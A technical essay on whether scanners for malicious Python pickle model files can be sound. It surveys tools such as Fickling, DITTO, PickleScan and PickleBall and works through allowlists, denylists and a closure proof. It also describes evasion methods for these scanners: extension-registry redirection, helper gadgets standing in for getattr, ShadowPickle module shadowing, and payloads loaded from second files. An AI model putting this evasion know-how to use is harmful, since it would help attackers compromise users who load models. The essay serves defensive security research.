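Alteration opcodes, such as SETITEM in the table, add entries to an existing object. If the object is a plain list or dictionary that the file has built, the result is completely predictable. For objects of other classes, according to Python's documentation, the machine adds entries using the class's own methods, so an alteration can run code just as a call can.

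A file can also change an object outside the model by importing something that already exists in the running program, such as a table of settings. The change then affects every part of the program that uses the table, including functions that the same file calls later. A tool that checks each opcode separately would miss this connection, because the change and the later call may each look harmless.

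Two further opcodes make the loader look up an object by an identifier. Python's standard loader raises an error on them unless the program supplies its own lookup code. PyTorch supplies such code to connect a model's structure with weights stored elsewhere in the archive. The lookup code also runs outside the pickle machine, but the loader's programmers write it, so a reviewer can check it once for all files.

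### Following a file without running it

A tool can continue past all these opcodes by using symbolic execution. It represents each unknown value with a symbol, much as algebra uses x for an unknown number.

Fickling works this way. It has its own version of the pickle machine, which follows the opcodes but never calls the functions they name, and it prints the result as an equivalent Python program. For the OrderedDict file, such a program would look roughly like this:

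```python
from collections import OrderedDict
v0 = OrderedDict()
v0["a"] = 1
result = v0
```

Here `v0` stands for whatever the call returns. The program is a sequence of steps with no loops or branches, because the pickle machine has none. This makes it far easier to analyze than ordinary Python. For example, Trail of Bits had Fickling flag calls whose results the file never uses. Such a call contributes nothing to the finished model, so the file's author may have wanted it for its side effects. Trail of Bits treated this as a much weaker sign of malice than an unsafe import.

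The method works at scale. Kellas and colleagues used Fickling to list the callables in pickle models from 1,500 popular Hugging Face repositories and got results for 1,426. The other 74 failed to download or to trace.

DITTO keeps more detailed records. It carries out routine opcodes as the real pickle machine would. When a security-sensitive opcode involves anything that isn't on a list of familiar callables, DITTO instead creates a uniquely numbered symbol and records the operation and inputs that produced it. If a later opcode uses that symbol, its result gets a new symbol linked to the first. These links form a graph connecting each unknown value to everything it came from. In the OrderedDict example, if that class were unfamiliar, DITTO would link the altered dictionary to the call that created it, and the call to the import.

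The scanner then discards the routine part of the record. It follows the links backwards from each call, alteration or unresolved import that needs attention, and keeps only what it reaches. For one malicious model from Hugging Face, this reduced 258 recorded states to two. The whole scanner is about 700 lines of Python, which suggests that following the opcodes is not the hard part.

If the emulation matches the real machine, a record like this includes everything the file requests, but a scanner must still decide whether those requests are harmful. DITTO gives the reduced record to a large language model, which judges whether the file's behavior is consistent with how a model is normally rebuilt. That judgment isn't guaranteed to be correct. A sound scanner could apply a stricter rule to the same record, such as rejecting every file whose record still contains a symbol that the scanner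 can't show to be harmless.

### A name that isn't in the file

Pickle's extension registry can make an import unreadable even when nothing has gone wrong. A pickle file normally spells out the full name of every class it uses, which takes up a lot of space in very small files. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), the design document for version 2 of the format, introduced a table that maps whole numbers to names. A program can register a class under a number, and its pickle files can then refer to the class by that number. The reference takes two bytes for numbers up to 255.

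The table belongs to the Python program that loads the file, not to the file itself, and numbers 240 to 255 are free for private use. Suppose an accounting program registers number 240 for its invoice class, and a game registers the same number for its chess piece class. The same two bytes then import the invoice class in one program and the chess piece class in the other. In a program that hasn't registered the number, they cause an error. The file alone therefore doesn't show which class its author meant.

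van Rossum and Peters saw this drawback themselves. They wanted pickle files to be "context-free", meaning that a file should load wherever the right modules are installed, with no other preparation. They warned that unrestrained use of the numbers could jeopardize this, and planned for a standards body to assign most of them. Programs that exchange files with private numbers have to agree on the meanings in some other way. Python may also remember which object a number led to last time, so the answer can depend on what the program loaded earlier.

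Examining the table on the machine where the file will load isn't enough either, because the table is an ordinary Python object whose contents can change during loading. Qin and colleagues found that a file can make such a change itself, so that a number leads to a dangerous function that the opcode does not identify. They built two test files to show this. The scanner ModelScan passed both as safe. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it didn't recognize one of the imports, and it didn't determine which function the number led to. Fickling couldn't process either file because of a bug in how it reads binary data.

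The conservative approach is not to resolve the number. DITTO tracks changes to the table, but it treats every import by number as unresolved and passes it on for further analysis. A sound scanner would reject the file, or at least treat the number as if it could refer to any function.

This caution probably has little downside. Python's extension registry starts out empty, so a number means nothing until some program registers it. Someone who wants strangers to load a model therefore has good reason to write out the names in full. A scanner can't determine exactly what a number refers to, but it can do without that information because harmless files hardly ever depend on it.

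### Can loops come back?

The pickle machine can't loop, but a function it calls can. A simple example is the text-file reader class in Python's documentation, whose `__setstate__` method reopens the file and reads past the lines the program had read before saving. The number of lines to skip comes from the pickle file, so a single BUILD opcode starts a loop that runs as many times as the file specifies. Somebody could change the number from two to two billion without adding an opcode.

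A file can get more control over a loop by calling a function that applies another function repeatedly. Python itself wrote such files for some years. In Python, `int | str` describes a value that is either an integer or text, and programs can save such descriptions. Storchaka (2021), in *Serialize the union type using only public API*, had Python save them as a request to apply the `|` operation along a list of types. For three types, loading combined the first two and then combined the result with the third. The file needed only one opcode for this, however long the list. Zijlstra (2025), in *Fix copying of unions with members that do not support __or__*, replaced this request with a single lookup. The stated reason, which was unrelated to security, was that some members of such lists don't support `|`. Files saved between the two changes still contain the older request.

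Neither Storchaka nor Zijlstra discusses scanning, but their code has consequences for it. Applying a function along a finite list creates a loop that runs at most once per item, so loading still finishes if the function always does. But Python's libraries also contain endless sequences, and applying a function along one of those can go on forever. Other ordinary library functions do arithmetic, compare values or pick an item from a list by its position, and picking by position can serve as a choice between alternatives.

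A file that could call all of these could probably carry out any computation without naming a function that accepts a program as text. Security researchers call such accidental computers "weird machines", a phrase Trail of Bits used when explaining why the simplicity of pickle's opcodes is misleading. If this is right, a loader could refuse every function that runs program text and the remaining files might still be impossible to judge exactly, depending on which functions it still allows. Anyone relying on a short list of permitted functions would have to check what those functions can do in combination as well as individually.

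A conservative scanner doesn't need to know how many times a loop runs, as with the earlier program that kept doubling x. It can assume that a function will call any function it receives as an argument, possibly many times and with unknown inputs. For the type descriptions, it would only need to know that applying `|` to types is harmless, however many times it happens.

A sound scanner for pickle therefore needs a description of everything that each callable it accepts might do or return. If the descriptions are accurate, the scanner only has to go through the opcodes once. It never has to analyze a loop, because any loops are inside the callables and the descriptions already cover them.

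Python had a crude form of this before version 2.3, when it refused to call certain functions and classes during loading unless somebody had marked them as safe. Van Rossum and Peters announced the removal of these checks, which they said gave "a false sense of security". Bugs made the checks easy to get around, and nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that an untrusted file could not run unwanted code. Pickle's small set of opcodes would not have shortened that audit much, because the audit would also have had to cover everything the marked functions could do.

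## Can every dangerous function in Python be listed?

A complete list of dangerous functions is possible in principle for a single computer, but very hard to get right. No list can be complete for every computer that a file might reach. Most scanners nevertheless depend on a denylist, a list of callables known to be dangerous. The scanner reads the names that a file imports and passes the file if none of them are on the list. Such a scanner is sound only if the list includes everything that could help a file do harm.

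Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that Python itself has few inherently dangerous functions, such as those that run program text or system commands. But many other functions call them, which makes it harder to list every dangerous function.

### Wrappers

Suppose `run` is a dangerous function that carries out any system command it receives. A programmer who wants a record of the commands might write this:

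```python
def run_and_log(command):
    print("Running:", command)
    return run(command)
```

A file that calls `run_and_log` can do anything that `run` can do, even though the name `run` doesn't appear in the file. So `run_and_log` has to go on the list too, and so does any function that passes its own argument to `run_and_log`. In general, a function is dangerous if it passes its caller's input to a dangerous function.

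People write wrappers around dangerous functions for good reasons. A testing tool has to start other programs, and a settings reader may open whatever file it is given. Security researchers call an ordinary library function a gadget if an attacker can use it to perform a dangerous operation. Anyone can write a wrapper around a wrapper, so the number of possible gadgets is unlimited and no finite list can include them all. Trail of Bits concluded that an effective denylist would have to cover virtually all existing Python libraries, which it called "impossible in practice".

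### One installation or all of them

The functions that people could write are not the same as the functions on a particular computer, and the wrapper argument is often used as if they were. A laptop on a given day has finitely many packages, with finitely many named functions. A complete denylist for that laptop therefore exists, and there is even a procedure for building it:

1. Start with the basic dangerous functions, D₀.
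2. Add every function on the machine that passes its caller's arguments to something already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

The procedure always ends because the machine eventually runs out of functions to add. But the finished list is only as good as D₀ and the test in step 2. Turing's theorem means no tool can apply that test perfectly to every function. A tool could still err on the safe side by listing every function it can't show to be safe, but the list would be much longer.

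A complete list of the dangerous functions on this laptop would contain the same information as a complete list of the harmless ones, since each contains what the other leaves out. But when a file names something that nobody has classified, a denylist lets it through, while an allowlist blocks it.

No list of dangerous functions can be complete for all Python installations, because it would have to include packages nobody has written yet. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages, and new ones appear every day. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites a count of over a hundred PyPI modules that support code execution, and notes that attackers can also publish their own.

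A file that names an obscure package fails on most machines, so an attacker who wants to reach strangers has good reason to use Python's standard library or packages that most model users have. This reduces the danger in practice because it leaves a much smaller set of functions to search, though the set changes with every release. It also doesn't cover attackers who ship their own module with the model, an option Pradhan and colleagues describe.

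### Attribute lookup

Even on one machine, a file can reach more than the functions it imports by name. Python objects have attributes, which programs look up by name. A module's functions are attributes of the module, a class's methods are attributes of the class, and each of these is an object with attributes of its own. The built-in function `getattr` takes an object and a piece of text and returns the object's attribute with that name. For example, `getattr("hello", "upper")` returns the method that puts "hello" into capitals.

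A file that can call `getattr` can start from a harmless-looking object and reach others that it never imports. Calls can also create new callables. For example, `functools.partial` takes a function and returns a version with some arguments already filled in, and a file can call it any number of times. So a file can produce an unlimited number of callables from the finite set of names it can start from on a given machine.

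A defender can add `getattr` itself to the list, and scanners generally do. But Liu and colleagues found four standard library functions that do the same job under other names. They call these functions helper gadgets because the functions do no damage themselves but give access to others that do.

Some omissions from a blocklist can be much worse than others. According to stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*, a page that tracks reported flaws in PickleScan, versions before 1.0.4 lacked one entry, and its absence let a file reach every function the scanner was supposed to block. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Until 2025 PickleScan also compared module names exactly, so an entry for a package did not cover its submodules.

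### How many gadgets are there?

Liu and colleagues searched the standard library of Python 3.10, along with NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, three packages that people who work with models often have installed. They first looked for functions whose code calls a known dangerous function, and found about 1,800.

Most of these were useless to an attacker. A function that always runs the same command contains a dangerous call, but its caller can't change what it does. The researchers used data-flow analysis, which traces where values go inside a program, to check whether anything the caller supplies can reach the dangerous call. That left 447 candidates. The system then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to generate exploit attempts for each candidate, and ran them to see whether they worked.

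The researchers confirmed 104 gadgets that this process produced and found 29 more by hand, for a total of 133. About half of them can run arbitrary code, and most of the rest can read or write files. More than half are in the standard library.

The filter also discarded some real gadgets. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 discarded functions and found that eight, or 5.33%, were potentially exploitable. They call this the false-negative rate, but it is a share of the discarded functions, nearly all of which were rightly discarded, so it makes the filter look better than it was. At that rate, the roughly 1,350 discarded functions would include about 70 potentially exploitable ones. The filter kept 447, so it probably lost around one in seven of the functions it was meant to find. Because the sample was small, the true number lost could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 140.

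The researchers accepted these losses on purpose. Their analysis looks at one function at a time, so it tends to miss cases where one method stores a value in an object and another method uses it later. Following such values everywhere would have produced too many false positives. That choice is sensible for finding many gadgets quickly, but a defender who wants a sound denylist has to find every gadget.

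The starting list was also incomplete. Thirteen of the gadgets that the researchers found by hand led to dangerous end points, called sinks, that were missing from it. Adding those sinks would fix these cases, but Liu and colleagues admit that it is "inherently difficult for any approach to anticipate and cover every possible sink". Their tool also reads only Python source code, so it can't analyze functions written in C, which are common in NumPy and the standard library.

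Liu and colleagues then tested four scanners on the 133 gadgets. The best, an online service from the security company Protect AI, missed 89%, and the other three missed nearly all of them. Those three results are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because a gadget was defined partly as a function that isn't on the scanner's denylist. The number of gadgets is more worrying, because the search covered only four collections of code and was known to miss some.

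### Can defenders catch up?

Defenders can run the same kind of search and add whatever it finds to their lists. Liu and colleagues recommend that platforms keep updating their scanners this way, and Protect AI upgraded its service after they reported their results. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, disclosed three flaws in PickleScan in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). It still argues that a denylist is a good compromise between safety and convenience as long as a team of researchers keeps it up to date.

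Updating denylists works against known attacks. Pradhan and colleagues found that six of eight defenses now catch a sample file from Liu and colleagues, though one of the six is PyTorch's restricted loader, which doesn't use a denylist. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a recent version of PickleScan caught every malicious file it managed to scan, but also flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. ModelScan, which relies mainly on a denylist, flagged only 4.9% of the benign files but missed 8.4% of the malicious ones.

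New gaps keep appearing, however. An advisory republished by the security company Corgea identified eight standard-library functions that could run commands but were missing from the denylist in PickleScan 1.0.3. That list had about 60 entries, some of them covering whole modules. The advisory's reporter argued that people can find such functions faster than the maintainers can block them. Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package, versions [,1.0.4)* (2026) dates what appears to be the same flaw to 3 March 2026, about six months after Liu and colleagues published their search of the standard library. Fickling's developers also had to add two missing modules to a list of unsafe imports in December 2025, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center.

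Public records don't clearly show how quickly the gaps are appearing. stack.watch counted 15 published vulnerabilities in PickleScan in the first half of 2026, compared with 7 in all of 2025, and about a dozen of the 15 involved missing list entries. But all 15 appeared within five days in June, and nine have identification numbers from 2025, so the increase reflects a backlog of paperwork at least as much as faster discovery.

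Scans of real uploads also suggest that the lists are still incomplete. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports 41 malicious models among 145,000 uploaded to three platforms between March and May 2026. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and another scanner, ModelAudit, 93%. Some of the misses may be due to file formats that a scanner doesn't support rather than gaps in its list. The comparison also favors ModelShield, the runtime detector that found the 41, because any malicious model it missed isn't counted.

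It is still unclear whether AI-driven searches are closing the gap. DeepSeek-V3 is an old model, and a current one would probably find more gadgets with less human help, which should benefit both attackers and defenders. Defenders can search a new release of a popular package thoroughly before most people install it, but attackers need only one function that the defenders overlooked.

The list contains functions that somebody has found a way to misuse. Even after a very good search, a function that isn't on the list may be harmless, or it may be dangerous in a way nobody has found yet, and the scanner treats both cases alike. Pradhan and colleagues call list updates a "soft patch" because they address individual symptoms of the problem. Absence from the list would prove a function harmless only if the list included every function that hadn't been shown to be harmless, and such a list would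 soon include functions that ordinary models need.

### What a name can't show

`getattr`, for example, is also used by benign models. Many files for YOLO, a popular family of models that detect objects in images, call it when they load. Qin and colleagues found that one from Ultralytics, the company behind recent versions, uses `getattr` to fetch the `forward` method of the part of the network that makes the detections. Another benign model uses it to look up fixed options in its training settings. JFrog's *Pickle-based model using getattr maliciously* adds that fastai, a library for training neural networks, also uses it legitimately.

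A scanner that checks only names must give the same verdict on any two files that import the same names. If one is harmless and the other harmful, the scanner will be wrong about at least one, however good its list is. For example, if the list omits `getattr`, the scanner passes files that use it to reach something dangerous. A sound scanner must therefore list `getattr`, even though it will then reject ordinary YOLO models.

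Scanners that list `getattr` often flag harmless files. Among the popular recent models that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labeled 21 files "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models adapted to a new task, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged every one. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face were wrongly flagged. It notes that Hugging Face's own transformers library automatically saves a settings file that uses `getattr`, and that these files are very common.

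Hugging Face's version of PickleScan has a middle category for names on neither its list of dangerous functions nor its list of safe ones. It shows these imports to users and lets them decide. In Qin and colleagues' sample, 2,998 of the 8,859 files with a scan result had the label "caution". Liu and colleagues doubt that users can do much with this information. Many gadgets have names that sound harmless, and people who keep seeing warnings on benign models will eventually stop reading them.

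Ohayon and colleagues try to avoid lists. They trained a classifier on 727 pickle files, using features such as how often each opcode occurs, and it did considerably better than existing scanners on their data. It also caught all nine files they tested that were crafted to evade detection. But attackers choose which opcodes go into their files, so a classifier trained on past attacks can't guarantee that it will catch new ones.

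JFrog's scanner checks which attributes a file requests through `getattr` and treats the call as safe only if none of them could lead to code execution. This can work well when the object and the attribute name are both clear from the file, but it may fail when either one comes from an earlier call. Even the YOLO example requires some outside knowledge, because the file requests the `forward` method of a particular class, but the method's code is in the Ultralytics package on the user's computer.

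## Can a file be judged without knowing the machine that will load it?

Only a file that imports nothing can be judged without knowing the machine that will load it. A pickle file only names the functions and classes it uses, so two people can load identical bytes and run different code. The software that opens the file also matters, because it determines which bytes the pickle virtual machine runs. For most files, a verdict has to specify which machines and loaders it covers.

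### One file, two results

Suppose a small package called `shelfkit` has a function that puts a list in order. Version 1 sorts from low to high, and version 2 sorts from high to low:

```python
# shelfkit, version 1
def arrange(items):
    return sorted(items)

# shelfkit, version 2
def arrange(items):
    return sorted(items, reverse=True)
```

A pickle file names `shelfkit.arrange` and calls it with the list 3, 1, 2. Now suppose that version 3 goes back to sorting from low to high, but also saves a copy of every list in the user's documents folder. The same file then has four possible outcomes:

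| `shelfkit` on the loading machine | Result of loading | Writes to the documents folder? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| Version 2 | 3, 2, 1 | No |
| Version 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| Not installed | Error | No |

If Harm includes writing to that folder, the file is harmful on one of these machines and harmless on the other three, although nobody has tampered with anything. A scanner that examined version 1 could correctly conclude that the file does not write to the folder, but that conclusion would be false for a user with version 3.

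According to *What can be pickled and unpickled?* in the Python documentation, the loading machine must be able to import the module named in the file, and that module must contain an object with the right name. Python doesn't check that this object is the same one the file's author had.

Names in real models can also change meaning between library versions. Kellas and colleagues saw this when they tested PickleBall, their tool that works out from a library's source code which callables its models need. One model for PyAnnote, an audio-processing library, used a class that earlier versions of the library had included in model files. The newer version kept only an unused stub under that name so that old files would still load.

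Some YOLO files refer to a class as `models.common.Conv`, while PickleBall expected `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Many projects have a folder called `models`, so on another machine the shorter name could easily refer to a different project's code.

### From the hub's server to the user's computer

A model hub typically scans a file on its own server and shows everyone the result. A reviewer who recognizes a name in the file knows what it usually means, but the user's machine may have different code under that name.

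Loading the example file depends on the loader, `arrange`, whatever `arrange` calls, the code that runs when Python imports `shelfkit`, and any data that this code reads, such as settings or the time. If these are all the same on both machines, loading has the same result and the verdict carries over, even if the machines differ in other ways.

Judging safety requires even less information, only a rough description of each callable. For example, "returns a list and changes nothing else" is true of `arrange` in versions 1 and 2, even though they return different lists. A hub could check that description against both releases and call the file safe for either, but it couldn't extend the verdict to version 3 before that version existed.

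The scanner's own rules can also vary between machines. DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, takes its list of familiar callables from whichever version of PyTorch is installed. Two copies of DITTO running with different PyTorch versions could therefore send different parts of the same file for further analysis.

### When an approved name leads to an attacker's code

In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues studied attacks that change the environment in which a file is loaded. In the most successful of their three ShadowPickle attacks, the attacker distributes a package that replaces a trusted Python module on the victim's machine. The attacker also distributes a model file that uses this module. The file imports only a name that scanners and restricted loaders approve, but on the victim's machine that name refers to the attacker's code.

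The researchers made 1,000 such files from popular models. PyTorch's restricted loader flagged 39 of them, but only because of an unrelated detail in how the files were laid out. After a small change to the layout, it flagged none.

PickleScan and ModelScan also flagged none of the 1,000, and Hugging Face's scanners passed the sample the researchers uploaded. Fickling flagged all 1,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 benign models, so its warnings did little to distinguish malicious models from benign ones. ModelTracer, which runs a file and watches what it does to the operating system, caught 821. It did better than most static scanners because it doesn't rely on what a name should mean.

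The attack works only if the victim first installs the attacker's package. Downloading and loading the model isn't enough, because on a machine without that package the name still refers to the genuine module.

It is therefore debatable whether ShadowPickle shows a failure of scanning. Soundness is relative to a stated set of environments, and Kellas et al. and Qin et al. both explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the libraries that load the model. Under that assumption, ShadowPickle doesn't contradict any of their claims about their tools. The assumption also makes practical sense. A package's code runs with the user's permissions as soon as a program imports it, so an attacker who has tampered with a library could do the damage without a model file.

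But this defense of scanners is a little too generous, because the person who publishes a model can also tell users what to install. Model repositories sometimes include a `requirements.txt` file, which lists packages that a user can install with one command. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 of these files among the 3,000 most-liked repositories for text-generation models, or about 1%. A search of all of Hugging Face found at least 1,000, the most its search will show. When users install the packages on an attacker's list, the attacker may control part of the environment as well as the model file. Splitting the attack between two downloads may also make it harder to spot, since a reviewer who checks only the model file sees an approved name and some data.

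On balance, ShadowPickle violates an assumption behind the scanner's verdict rather than exposing a flaw in its reasoning. Scanning still fails if the user sees only "safe" and never learns of the assumption.

A partial repair is possible on the user's machine. Pradhan and colleagues modified PyTorch's restricted loader to check where on the disk a trusted built-in module comes from. The modified loader flagged all 1,000 files, and its false alarms stayed at 54 out of 3,000 benign models. A scanner on a hub's server can't make this check because it has no access to the user's disk. The check stops this particular attack, but it doesn't prove that the environment is clean. It runs inside that environment, so an attacker's package that has already run could in principle interfere with it.

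### Which loader will open the file?

A verdict also depends on the loader, including the framework, its version and its settings. Digregorio and colleagues point to switches in Keras and PyTorch that turn restrictions on or off. PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6, but other libraries can override that default. Liu and colleagues found that NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building models, overrides it to keep its own models working. Kellas and colleagues report the same of flair, a language-processing library. A user with a recent version of PyTorch may therefore load files without restrictions and not know it.

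Frameworks also look for pickle data in different places. Liu and colleagues traced the code of five frameworks (NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo), checked the results by hand, and found 22 routes from public loading functions to the point where the framework loads pickle data. There are so many partly because frameworks pack models into archives or compress them, and partly because developers keep supporting older formats.

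To test scanners on these routes, the researchers used a call that is on every scanner's list of dangerous functions. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 routes, and the best scanner only partly covered the other three. Improving the list wouldn't have helped, because the scanners never got as far as reading the function names.

The researchers also found nine kinds of file that could make a scanner stop with an error while the framework still loaded them. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners. This problem is simpler to fix, because a sound scanner can reject any file it fails to read to the end. It would also have to reject any file in which it can't find the pickle data, unless it can show that the loader won't find any either.

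Users face a similar difficulty when a hub shows no scan result. Among popular recent models, Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid scan result from Hugging Face. They inspected these files and found nothing malicious, but users could not have inferred that from the lack of a warning.

The set of routes changes as developers update their frameworks. After Liu and colleagues reported their findings, the Keras team closed one route in version 3.9.0, so a file that relied on it could run code under an earlier version but not under 3.9.0. The TorchServe team replied that the route in its software, which runs PyTorch models on servers, was an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one of the two routes in NeMo and put off a decision on the other for a year, because it couldn't fix that route "without rendering the application unusable".

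### Letting the framework find the data

Most scanners contain their own code for unpacking model files. To be sound, this code would have to find pickle data in the same places as every supported framework, even in damaged or unusual files. Programmers would also have to update it whenever a framework changed.

DITTO avoids this work by using the framework's own loading function to locate the pickle data. Qin and colleagues report that DITTO scanned all 1,051 files in their benchmark, while ModelScan scanned 833.

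The researchers say this design guarantees that DITTO scans every pickle program in a file "when a matching loader is specified". DITTO supports six loading functions and chooses one from the file's extension unless the user names one. Extensions are unreliable because different frameworks can share them. If DITTO picks the wrong function, it may examine different data from what the user's framework will run. The researchers assume that users know how they will load a model, which seems reasonable for someone scanning a file on their own computer. A hub has to guess which function its users will need. It could try all six and report the worst result, but this would take longer and probably cause more false alarms.

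The framework's version matters too. Qin and colleagues left Keras files out of their survey because Keras no longer loads pickle data in the way Liu and colleagues had found. That is sensible for current versions, but it doesn't help users of older ones.

Running the framework's unpacking code on an untrusted file during the scan also adds a risk, because an attacker could exploit a bug in that code to compromise the scanner. It would be wise to run even this kind of static scan in a sandbox.

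### Files that load other files

Some models open more files after they load. Kellas and colleagues found two benign models from the speech library MeloTTS that loaded correctly under PickleBall but failed when used, because the program then loaded a second pickle file that called something PickleBall didn't permit.

Attackers can keep harmful instructions out of the file that a scanner examines. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine malicious models, three of which loaded their harmful instructions separately while running. For those three, the file ModelScan examined contained the request to load more data but not the instructions themselves.

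A sound scanner must therefore treat a request to load another pickle file as a request to run it. If the second file is part of the same download, the scanner can examine both and give one verdict on the pair. If the first file instead fetches the second from the internet, or loads whatever is at a certain path on the user's disk, the scanner has nothing fixed to examine and should reject the first file. Files that the program opens only later, as in the MeloTTS case, need their own verdict.

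### A verdict with conditions

A defensible verdict has to say what it assumes. For the example file, it might read:

> Loading the file with this hash writes nothing to the documents folder and opens no network connection if the standard Python 3.13 pickle loader loads it in a new process, with an unmodified copy of `shelfkit` 1 or 2 and no other packages installed.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's bytes. For practical purposes, any change to the file gives a different hash.

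This verdict can be proved or refuted, and users can check whether it applies to them. It does not establish whether the file is safe on a machine with version 3. It is sound only for this loader, these package versions and this definition of harm, and most people would expect the word "safe" on a web page to cover more.

Users can meet the condition about versions by pinning, which means installing one exact version of each package. Pinning prevents an accidental move from version 1 to version 3, but two different packages can both be labelled version 1. Checking the package's hash as well shows that the user has the same code that the scanner examined.

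The hash doesn't show that the code is harmless, so the list of hashes has to come from whoever examined the packages and issued the verdict. If the list comes with the model, an attacker can include the correct hash of a malicious package, and the check will succeed.

The check must also cover everything on the machine that could affect loading, because in ShadowPickle an additional package replaced part of Python itself. Checking hashes during installation doesn't detect later changes to the files, and it doesn't cover the state of a running program, such as Python's extension registry. It may be simplest to distribute the whole environment as a container image, which packages all the files a program needs, including Python. The image can have a single hash, and the user can start a new process from it for each model.

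Pinning makes security updates more awkward. Someone who keeps an old version of PyTorch so that a verdict stays valid also keeps that version's flaws, and a newly discovered flaw may mean the verdict was wrong all along. Scanners would therefore have to issue new verdicts as packages change.

Automation could make this manageable. PickleBall took less than 30 seconds per library to list the callables its models use. Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall's lists for FlagEmbedding, a text search library, from before and after an update. About 90% of the callables on either list were on both, and the same models still loaded. These lists show which callables a model needs, but somebody still has to establish that those callables are harmless.

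## Can a list of permitted functions make the verdict sound?

A list of permitted functions can make the verdict sound if no sequence of permitted calls does harm, whatever values a file constructs and passes to them. Unlike a denylist, an allowlist rejects every function that nobody has examined. But somebody still has to show that the permitted functions are harmless in combination as well as individually.

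### The closure condition

A loader can enforce an allowlist by stopping as soon as a file references a callable outside it. But whether a permitted call does harm can depend on its arguments, which may come from earlier calls. A condition for soundness therefore has to cover every object that a file could obtain.

Mathematicians call a set closed under an operation if the operation never leads out of the set. For example, the whole numbers are closed under addition but not under division. Write G for a set of values. The allowlist A is closed if there is a G with these four properties:

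1. G contains every plain value that an opcode can create (numbers, text, empty lists and so on), every collection made from members of G, and every callable in A.
2. When the loader calls something in A with arguments from G, nothing in Harm happens, and any result is also in G.
3. When the loader alters a member of G using other members of G, nothing in Harm happens.
4. These calls and alterations never turn a member of G into something outside it, and never change the program in a way that makes the other properties fail.

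If A is closed, loading a file can't do harm. The proof is by induction over the opcodes. The claim is that, however many opcodes the loader has carried out, everything on the stack and in the memo belongs to G, and nothing in Harm has happened. This is true at the start, when both are empty. Suppose it is true at some later point, and consider the next opcode:

- If the opcode creates a plain value or groups existing values into a collection, the result is in G by property 1.
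- If it moves or copies a value, nothing new appears.
- If it imports a name, the loader either finds the name in A or stops. The loader already has the objects in A, so no module's code runs.
- If it calls something, the loader first checks that the callable is in A, even if an earlier call returned it. The arguments are in G, so property 2 applies.
- If it alters an object, properties 3 and 4 apply.
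- If it looks up an object by an identifier, it runs the loader's own lookup code, which has to satisfy property 2 as well.
- If it is STOP, the loader returns a member of G.

The claim is therefore still true after the opcode, and so it is true for files of any length.

The proof holds even if a call never finishes, because property 2 rules out harm while the call runs. If a frozen computer counts as harm, the proof needs a further requirement that every call finishes within a reasonable amount of time and memory. The proof also assumes that the names on the list refer to the code that somebody examined, which is false if an attacker has replaced a module.

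A scanner that accepts every file naming only permitted callables is sound only if no sequence of permitted calls can do harm. If one can, somebody can write a file that makes exactly those calls, and the scanner will pass it. A scanner that also examines arguments can permit a function for some uses and not for others.

No program can decide for every possible list whether it is closed, since that would again require judging arbitrary code. But the people who write a list can leave out any function whose behavior is hard to establish. They need to check the list only once for each version of it and the libraries behind it, and the result covers every file, whereas a scanner that judges each file separately has to handle whatever attackers send.

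### Harmless alone, harmful together

Suppose Harm means changing any of the user's files, and a made-up library has two functions:

```python
def find(path):
    """Return a handle for the file at this path. Changes nothing."""

def clear(handle):
    """Empty the file behind this handle. Rejects anything else."""
```

Suppose also that `find` is the only way for a model file to get a handle. Then the three possible allowlists have these results:

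| Permitted functions | What a model file can do | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Collect handles | Yes |
| `clear` | Cause errors, because it has no handle to pass | Yes |
| `find` and `clear` | Empty any file that the user can change | No |

A reviewer who tested `clear` on every number, string and list that a file can contain would find nothing wrong. But permitting `find` adds handles to G, and `clear` does harm when it is given a handle.

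The reviewer could instead require each function to be harmless for every argument. That would correctly exclude `clear`, but also many useful functions. For example, Python's sorting function compares items using the items' own methods, so it is harmless for a list of numbers but not necessarily for a list of objects from an unknown class. Choosing a suitable G lets a reviewer permit sorting as long as no such objects can reach the sorting function.

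Functions can also interact without passing each other anything. One might change the program's default folder, and another might write to whatever the default folder is. Property 4 is meant to cover such cases.

Testing combinations directly soon becomes impractical. A list of 60 functions has 3,600 ordered pairs and 216,000 sequences of three, before counting different arguments. With a suitable G, the reviewer needs to examine each of the 60 functions only once, against everything in G.

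Trail of Bits used four criteria for Fickling's allowlist that do part of this job. A permitted import must not be able to:

- run code or lead to code running;
- get or set the attributes or items of objects;
- import other Python objects or obtain references to ones already loaded;
- start another round of deserialization, such as loading a pickle inside a pickle.

The second and third criteria limit what a file can obtain, much as G does. Trail of Bits concluded from published attacks and its own team's knowledge that a file whose imports all meet the criteria can't carry an exploit. That is good evidence but not a proof. The criteria also mainly concern running code. Read literally, they would permit both `find` and `clear`, although a human reviewer would surely leave `clear` off the list.

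### Checking before loading or during it

A scanner can check the names in a file against an allowlist before loading, or a loader can enforce the list during loading. PyTorch supports both, with a restricted loader and a function that lists which names in a file the loader doesn't permit.

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* warns that this function can miss types that a file builds during loading. In its NumPy example, a user permits every name the function reports, but loading still fails. A permitted call creates an object whose class the file never names, and the loader does not restore the object's state because that class isn't on the list.

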